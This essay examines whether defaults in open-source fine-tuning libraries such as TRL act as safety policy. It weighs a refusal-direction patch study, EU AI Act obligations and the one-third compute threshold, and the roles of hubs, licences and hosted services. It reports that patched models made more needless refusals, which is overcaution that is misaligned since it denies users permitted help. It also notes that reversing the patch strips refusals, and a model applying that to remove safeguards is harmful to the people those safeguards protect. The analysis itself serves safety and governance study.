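Both safety scores rose in every family, but so did needless refusals. For the largest models, the rate of needless refusals rose from 58.9% to 66.5% on test sets designed to provoke them. Three of the eight smallest Llama models got worse overall, by 1.1 to 2.0 points. For one of these, using ordinary instructions as the harmless prompts changed a 1.8-point loss into a 0.5-point gain, so a better choice of prompts may reduce the side effects.

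The patch also had less damage to repair than the averages suggest. The eight small Llama models scored on average 4.9 points below the original chat model on harmful requests, but one of them was the base model, which had never been through the chat model's post-training. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points. The Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B groups lost nothing on average on this score. A library that applied the patch by default would make many models more cautious than their developers intended.

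The size of the gains is uncertain too. Han and Takahashi found the directions using prompts from the same benchmarks they tested on, although they didn't use any prompt for both. Each verdict was the majority vote of three judge models, and using only one judge sometimes turned a safety gain into a loss.

The patch could also help an attacker, because reversing its sign weakens refusals. Han and Takahashi therefore recommend releasing such patches in stages, after a review for misuse. The added risk is probably small for popular models, since specialised tools for removing refusals are already public.

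### Forks and volunteers

Anyone can copy an open-source library and delete a feature they dislike, and Axolotl or Unsloth could override a new TRL default. This is a strong objection to features meant to stop deliberate misuse, but a much weaker one to features meant to keep refusals from being weakened by accident, since a user who doesn't know that fine-tuning can do this has no reason to look for a version without the safety test. But a feature that slows training or adds unwanted refusals would give ordinary users a reason to switch, and the maintainers would lose their influence over those users' models.

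Another objection is that safer defaults would make volunteers responsible for regulating models. Hundreds of people have contributed to TRL, and nobody chose them to decide what a model should refuse. Some can't afford to run the experiments, as ingambe couldn't when proposing the change to GRPO. But Hugging Face is a company with paid staff and could run the tests itself. The objection is also stronger against adding refusals to people's data, which requires a judgement about acceptable behaviour, than against publishing a harmful-response rate, which leaves most of that judgement to the user.

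### What EU law asks of tool makers

The European Union's AI Act puts most of its duties on the companies that provide AI systems and models. It has special rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, education or critical infrastructure. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires the provider of such a system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its tools and components. The agreement covers the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply.

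The paragraph has an exemption for free and open-source software. People who publish a tool or component on those terms don't need an agreement, unless what they publish is itself a general-purpose model. So TRL's maintainers don't need one with a company that uses TRL to build a high-risk recruitment system. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, kept this exemption. The new text adds AI models to the supplies that need an agreement, compared with the original wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25*.

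The European Commission's *Recital 89* explains the exemption and says that developers of open-source tools should be "encouraged" to adopt documentation such as model cards and data sheets. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties of their own. Adding a safety field to automatic model cards would fit this encouragement, but the Act doesn't require libraries to do it.

Lawmakers could narrow the exemption, for example by requiring widely used libraries to test their defaults. The Center for Data Innovation's *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open Source AI* (2024) argues that the Act is already complex enough to discourage projects that rely on individual contributors without company backing. That argument is weaker for TRL than for smaller libraries, which would probably find it harder to comply.

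### People who modify a model

The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who fine-tunes such a model becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, they need to document only their own changes and new data.

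Ordinary fine-tuning is nowhere near this threshold. A common approximation puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token. The number of parameters cancels out when someone trains the same model further, so only the numbers of tokens matter. For 10 million tokens of fine-tuning, counting every pass, and 15 trillion tokens of pre-training, the share is

10,000,000 / 15,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00000067

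This is less than one millionth. To reach a third, the user would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, or 500,000 times as many.

According to Freshfields, if the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold depends on the type of model. It is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced models, and a third of 10²³ for others. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly 1/70,000 of the lower threshold.

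The one-third rule comes from non-binding guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The underlying test, which PYMNTS quotes, is whether the change is significant for the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes a case-by-case assessment in which exceeding a third generally creates a presumption that the change is significant. *EU AI Act News* (Mayer Brown, 2026) dates guidelines on these models to 2026, which may mean the Commission revised them, but mentions no change to the one-third rule.

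A compute threshold is easy to apply and spares hobbyists much paperwork, but it is a very poor measure of safety. Removing safety training takes so little compute that it would fall below the threshold, as would harmless fine-tuning on recipes. A regulator might argue that removing refusals significantly changes a model's systemic risk regardless of compute, but the Commission's FAQ gives little support for this reading.

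What a person uses the model for can affect their legal duties much more than how they train it. Under Article 25, someone who adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants, becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all of a provider's duties. The Omnibus delayed those duties until 2 December 2027 for most such uses, according to Mayer Brown.

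The Omnibus also bans companies from selling AI systems that lack reasonable measures to stop them from producing child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The rule covers images, video and audio, so it hardly affects text models, but it shows that lawmakers can require a safeguard without a compute threshold.

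Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. These powers don't extend to people who only maintain an open-source training library.

### Licences, hubs and hosted services

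Several other parties could also act, and some of them can see much more than a library's maintainers can:

| Who | Sees the training data | Can test the finished model | Can refuse or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library maintainers | No | Only through code that the user runs | No |
| Public hub | Only if the user uploads them | Yes, if the user publishes it there | Can remove its own copy |
| Hosted fine-tuning service | Yes | Yes | Yes |
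| Developer of the open-weight model | No | Yes, if the user publishes it | Can enforce a licence, but can't recall the weights |

A model's developer can restrict fine-tuning through the licence. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests clauses that limit the kinds of modification, give the developer a right to audit, or make the modifier pay fines that result from a breach. But developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the AI Act's duties only if their licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model freely. A developer who prohibits removing safety training could therefore lose those exemptions. The clause would also be hard to enforce against anonymous publishers, and someone whose fine-tuning accidentally stops a model from refusing harmful requests may not know that they have broken it.

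A hub such as Hugging Face could require publishers to fill in a safety field before it lists a fine-tuned model, and this would cover models trained with any library. It could also remove models that no longer refuse harmful requests, or add warnings to them. Hugging Face has evidently not removed all such models, since researchers have found thousands of them there. Strict rules might push publishers to other sites, and they wouldn't affect the many models that people never publish.

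A hosted service trains the model on its own computers, so it has the most control. It can screen the data, test the model before the customer uses it and close the accounts of customers who misuse it. The distinction between services and libraries isn't sharp. Tinker, for example, is a managed cloud service, but its customers build their own training methods from basic components, and Hugging Face included it in its comparison of libraries.

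Screening data wouldn't prevent most accidental losses, because the data are harmless. No reasonable filter would have rejected the school mathematics problems that weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, but testing the finished model would have revealed the change. This protection requires the customer to give up some privacy, however, which may rule out a hosted service for medical or legal records.

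### Whether "policy" is the right word

TRL's defaults don't fit the usual meaning of "policy" well, which is something that a person or body with authority adopts for a purpose. Hugging Face says the project never made "a deliberate decision to become a library", and that its maintainers discovered it was one after others had built on it. Since the maintainers hadn't planned to run shared infrastructure, they are very unlikely to have planned how thousands of other people's models should respond to harmful requests.

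The effects of defaults also vary more than those of an ordinary policy. The same learning rate made some of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' models safer and others less safe, depending on the model and the data. A user can override a default without permission by typing one number. Critics of the word "policy" could add that it may lead lawmakers to treat maintainers like public officials, and that "side effect" would be more accurate.

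On the other hand, people often judge a rule by its effects. An employer's minimum height can exclude most women even if nobody intended it to, and a court may still ask the employer to justify it. Maintainers are also better placed to act than their users, because they can change a default once, while thousands of users would each have to learn that the setting matters.

Whether the maintainers intended a setting's effect also matters less once they know about it. If a study found that a default weakened refusals and the maintainers kept it, they would have made a decision about safety, perhaps a reasonable one. It would then be fair to call the default a policy, although that would have been misleading before the study.

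By this standard, some defaults are closer to policies than others. The maintainer who contributed the GRPO trainer had named safety as one purpose of its drift penalty before Hugging Face switched the penalty off, so that change comes fairly close to a policy decision. The default beta for DPO came from the appendix of a research paper, and there is no sign that anyone considered refusals when choosing it. The gradient-accumulation error wasn't a policy at all, because the people who wrote the code didn't know about it.
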